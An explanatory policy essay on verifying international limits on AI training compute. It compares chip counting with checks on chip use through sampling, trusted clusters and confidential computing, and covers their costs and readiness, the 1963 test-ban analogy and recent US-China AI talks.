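On 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8% of a year's chip-hours. Suppose the verifier picks chip-hours at random and checks what each chip was doing. One sample has a 92% chance of missing the run. For 36 samples, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.92 multiplied by itself 36 times, or just under 5%. Smaller runs need more samples:

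| Size of hidden run | Share of chip-hours | Samples for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8% | 28 | 36 | 56 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8% | 287 | 373 | 574 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.08% | 2,878 | 3,744 | 5,755 |

To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on this cluster, compute accounting needs an estimate accurate to within 0.8%, whereas sampling needs 373 reliable checks. For a given share of bad records, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, as with checking serial numbers. But on a cluster ten times as large, a run of a given size would make up a tenth as large a share of the records, so finding it would take about ten times as many samples.

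These figures assume that the records are complete. Sampling the records cannot reveal a training run that the operator left out of them, or a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about. A set of clean samples shows only that few of the existing records are false.

The verifier also has to choose the samples at random, after the operator has committed to the records. Every chip-hour must have the same chance of being chosen, which is hard to achieve with traffic records. A training job could use 8% of the chip-hours but produce only a millionth of the outgoing traffic, so 36 random pieces of traffic would almost certainly miss it. The operator therefore has to declare what every chip was doing at every hour, and the verifier has to sample from that schedule. Even then, the operator could account for a sampled hour with genuine inference that took only half of it.

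Finally, these sample sizes assume that the verifier recognises every bad sample it picks. If a skilled forger could pass half the checks, the verifier would need 74 samples instead of 36 for the larger run, and 748 instead of 373 for the run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the forger could pass every check, no number of samples would be enough, so the weaknesses of proof-of-learning matter more than the sample size.

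Honest records must also pass reliably. If 1% of them fail because of rounding or faulty equipment, 373 samples will produce about four false alarms, and a dishonest operator could try to pass off a real violation as another false alarm. Exact matching would help by removing rounding differences, the most common innocent explanation.

Re-running the samples takes little computation. If a run uses 32,000 H100s and each update takes a second, repeating 100 updates takes about 890 chip-hours. Even if all 373 samples were that large, they would need about 330,000 chip-hours, or 0.04% of what the cluster provides in a year. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish them in two weeks if it had enough memory for the model and ran as efficiently as the original.

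## Secrecy, cost and readiness of the two approaches

Re-running samples uses few chip-hours, but the machines that do it need the model's weights, its code and either the training data or the customers' requests. These are some of a developer's most valuable secrets. A rival that copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it.

Counting chips requires none of this, although the list of chips and their locations is sensitive. A rival could learn from it how much computing power a country has and which buildings to attack or sabotage to reduce that power. Baker thinks governments could accept that. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The precedent is less reassuring for secret military data centres, because a government would first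 have to admit that they exist.

| Check | What the verifier needs | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Locations, chip types, quantities, links | The country's computing power and its most important sites |
| Chip-hour balance | Hours of use, amount of declared work | The size of the largest training runs |
| Power measurements | Readings over time | When training starts, stops or fails |
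| Re-running samples | Weights, code, data, customers' requests | The model, how the developer made it, and what customers asked |

Chip-hour totals and power readings contain no weights or data, but they can reveal secrets. In August 2026, an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, warned that regular reports of total computation could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's chips are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images and hiring patterns. In a few years, better software might let analysts learn more from the stored reports.

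Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) considers such worries manageable for industry-level technical figures, because most leading companies in both countries probably understand those figures already. That is plausible for general facts about how computation affects a model's abilities, but a company's competitors don't have a monthly record of its chip use.

### Checking a model without handing it over

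A trusted cluster is a small group of AI chips that both sides have inspected and physically secured. The operator sends it the weights and data for a sample of computations, an agreed program repeats them, and the verifier learns only whether the results match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such cluster, a "mutually verified" data centre, together with simple verification devices in ordinary data centres.

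The answers reveal very little. If the verifier checks 373 samples, it receives 373 bits, while a terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion. Data could still leak in other ways, so the operator has to trust that the chips have no hidden functions, that the program sends out nothing else, and that nobody tampers with the machines after the inspection. The verifier has to trust the same machines to reject a forged sample. Each side is likely to distrust chips from the other's suppliers, and Baker and colleagues list building clusters that both sides can secure among the open problems.

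Confidential computing would let operators use their own chips. The chip runs a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep out even the chip's owner. It then signs a report identifying the program, with a key the manufacturer put in the chip. An operator could run an agreed test on its model this way and send the verifier the signed result without sharing the weights.

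H100s already have this feature, but Nvidia designed it for cloud customers, not for inspections between hostile states. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the existing versions don't support jobs that run on several chips, although Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will. Attackers have repeatedly broken similar protections on Intel processors. They can also learn about the sealed data by measuring a processor's power use, and the designers of these systems generally don't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

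A state could break into individual chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The paper treats a hidden function added at the factory as more serious, since it would affect every chip in a production run. Both parties therefore have to trust the manufacturer, and a Chinese government that relied on Nvidia's keys would be trusting an American company.

Mathematical proofs could reduce the need for trusted hardware. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing weights or data. This is true in principle, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and proposed a jointly trusted cluster instead. For now, cryptography is more useful for protecting records, for example with hashes, than for proving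 that months of training followed the rules.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. As War on the Rocks recounts, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

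The article argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose seismometers recorded 20 suspicious events in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have had a 15% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. Each extra visit would have improved the odds but also given foreign officials another opportunity to spy.

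According to the article, AI verification has the same problem, because measures that give more assurance may also expose more secrets. It compares missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is about as visible as a silo, but an inspector has to look inside to learn what it is doing, as with a fermenter. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can find a banned training run in power readings can probably find other things in them too.

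The comparison with 1963 works well for site visits but less well for re-running. Each visit shows inspectors another building, whereas re-running more samples doesn't necessarily expose more secrets. If a trusted cluster is secure, increasing the samples from 36 to 373 gives the verifier about ten times as many answers and no access to the model. If the cluster leaks, one sample could expose all the weights. Negotiators would therefore probably argue more about whether to trust the equipment than about the number of checks.

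The article's standard is that the inspected party should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. It treats the idea that AI monitoring could meet this standard against a hostile state as conjecture. If monitoring can't, governments might agree to limit only what they can easily check, as they did in the 1963 nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union then went on testing underground for decades. An agreement that limited chips but not their use could similarly leave each side free to train whatever its chips allowed.

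### What the checks would cost

The inspections themselves are unlikely to be the main expense. Baker roughly estimated that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips in data centres would be similar to or lower than those that states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

A trusted cluster would also be cheap compared with the data centres it checks. At the earlier estimate of half a million dollars for 16 H100s, 1,000 of them would cost a little over $30 million, or 1% of the price of the 100,000 chips in the example. Baker and colleagues warn that verification through features built into chips may require operators to replace insecure chips, which would cost more than $3 billion for that site at the same prices.

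Slower training could be expensive too. If recording every update slowed a cluster of 100,000 H100s by 19%, as in the worst case of Liu and Sharma's two-chip test, the developer would need about 19,000 more chips to maintain its training speed, which would cost roughly $600 million.

A cap on chips avoids these costs, but it also prevents harmless work. Under a strict cap, that loss is probably much larger than the costs avoided.

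### What inspectors could start with

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Those most relevant here are:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud billing records, rough power monitoring |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | A chip register, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Secure counters in chips, TEE reports on declared work, proof of training |
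| Speculative | Large training runs that start only when several governments sign off cryptographically |

Counting chips is much closer to ready than checking how they are used. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from March 2026, says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras "almost immediately with current technology". It says chips need better protection against tampering before anyone relies on them to report their own location or activity. Avellar and Grunewald chose their export checks because governments could introduce them in about a year.

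*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure counters in chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have them. If work had started in April 2026, the counters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They consider rules about computation in data centres unverifiable today but verifiable five years after governments begin a serious effort ("a few years" in their summary). They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly, both of which make verification harder. Their estimate is shorter partly because their scheme adds separate devices to data centres, so it doesn't have to wait for a new generation of AI chips.

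Growth in the chip stock could speed up the switch to chips with secure counters. If every new chip had a counter and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips with counters would provide 85% of the world's computing power after two years. But the older chips without counters, equivalent to 17 million H100s, could still train many models.

Waiting also risks losing the chance to impose new chip features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that governments can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is working to end its dependence on those companies.

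*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent assessment, gives less reason to expect quick results. Published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, it discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

### The weakest check

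Baker and colleagues' weakest-link argument implies that if a government relies only on whichever approach is ready, a violator who knows this will use whichever chips are watched less closely.

The percentages below are invented to show the effect for a ban on large training runs. A violator can train on either undeclared or declared chips.

| Verification | Chance of catching a run on undeclared chips | Chance of catching a run on declared chips | Chance against a well-informed violator |
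|---|---|---|---|
| Good chip count, no checks on use | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Good checks on use, poor search for undeclared chips | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Better checks on use, same poor search | 20% | 99% | 20% |
| Both good | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Improving the checks on declared chips from 90% to 99% achieves nothing here, because the violator will use undeclared ones. Money is better spent on whichever check is weakest. An ownership cap could still rely on a chip count, because a declared chip can't be used to break that rule. The argument may also be too pessimistic if the violator has to guess which check is weakest.

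Several independent methods can strengthen the same check. Besides chip features, network devices and sensors, Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology and apply to hidden sites as well as declared ones. If 50 people know about a secret cluster and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, which would raise the 20% in the table to 71%. If only five people knew, it would rise to 28%. A government could lower the figure further by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families.

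### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Later that year, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A retired American general told KPBS, in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), that years of unofficial meetings between experts had made this agreement possible.

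In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said he expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep humans in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The two sides are also setting up a channel for warnings about serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* (2026) reports that Bessent has suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons.

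None of these accounts lists verification as an agenda item. An incident channel doesn't require verification, because each government decides what to report. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026) expected a notification system but no comprehensive rules on AI.

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November changed little. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (2026). The next day, TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* (2026) reported that he said they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms.

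VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the US and Chinese leaders' understanding on military AI doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The understanding would also be unusually hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to remain difficult to check even after five years of work.

The United States and China are in conflict over chips, which makes a joint inventory harder to negotiate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting didn't mention chips, although the United States had tightened its controls on rented chips that week. If asked to list its chips, China could easily conclude that doing so would help the United States enforce its export controls. The presidents may return to AI in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit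 in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Which approach should come first

The strongest reason to count and restrict chips first is that inspectors can already do it. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they don't want a halt to wait for better equipment. They would have inspectors check how chips are used where possible, and switch off the chips that can't be checked. A United Nations brief with less drastic aims supports a similar order. As CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises it, verification could begin with tracking computing power and move towards systems built into the hardware.

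Others want governments to develop checks on use now, so that an agreement can restrict dangerous work without stopping the rest. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) that verification would let both countries slow down without relying on trust alone. Checks on use are more attractive to companies and customers, but they depend on equipment that nobody has yet tested against a determined state.

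These two groups disagree mainly about how long the world can wait. Someone who expects extremely dangerous models within two or three years has little use for a system that won't be ready for five, while someone who expects them later may see a strict cap as a large and unnecessary loss. Both groups need a chip inventory, because checks on how chips are used start from the number of chips available. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can quickly expand. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

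Some critics doubt that either approach can support an agreement. The scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all such computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the strongest sceptical position and notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. But at two bytes per weight, a model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes, about 2% of the size of the largest openly available models. Mueller's objection would be much stronger if developers could train the largest models this way.

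Other doubts are political. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls. War on the Rocks observes that a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, however good the technology. Better verification may still make an agreement more attractive to undecided governments, but *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* found no clear consensus on how much a fully tested system would affect their decisions.
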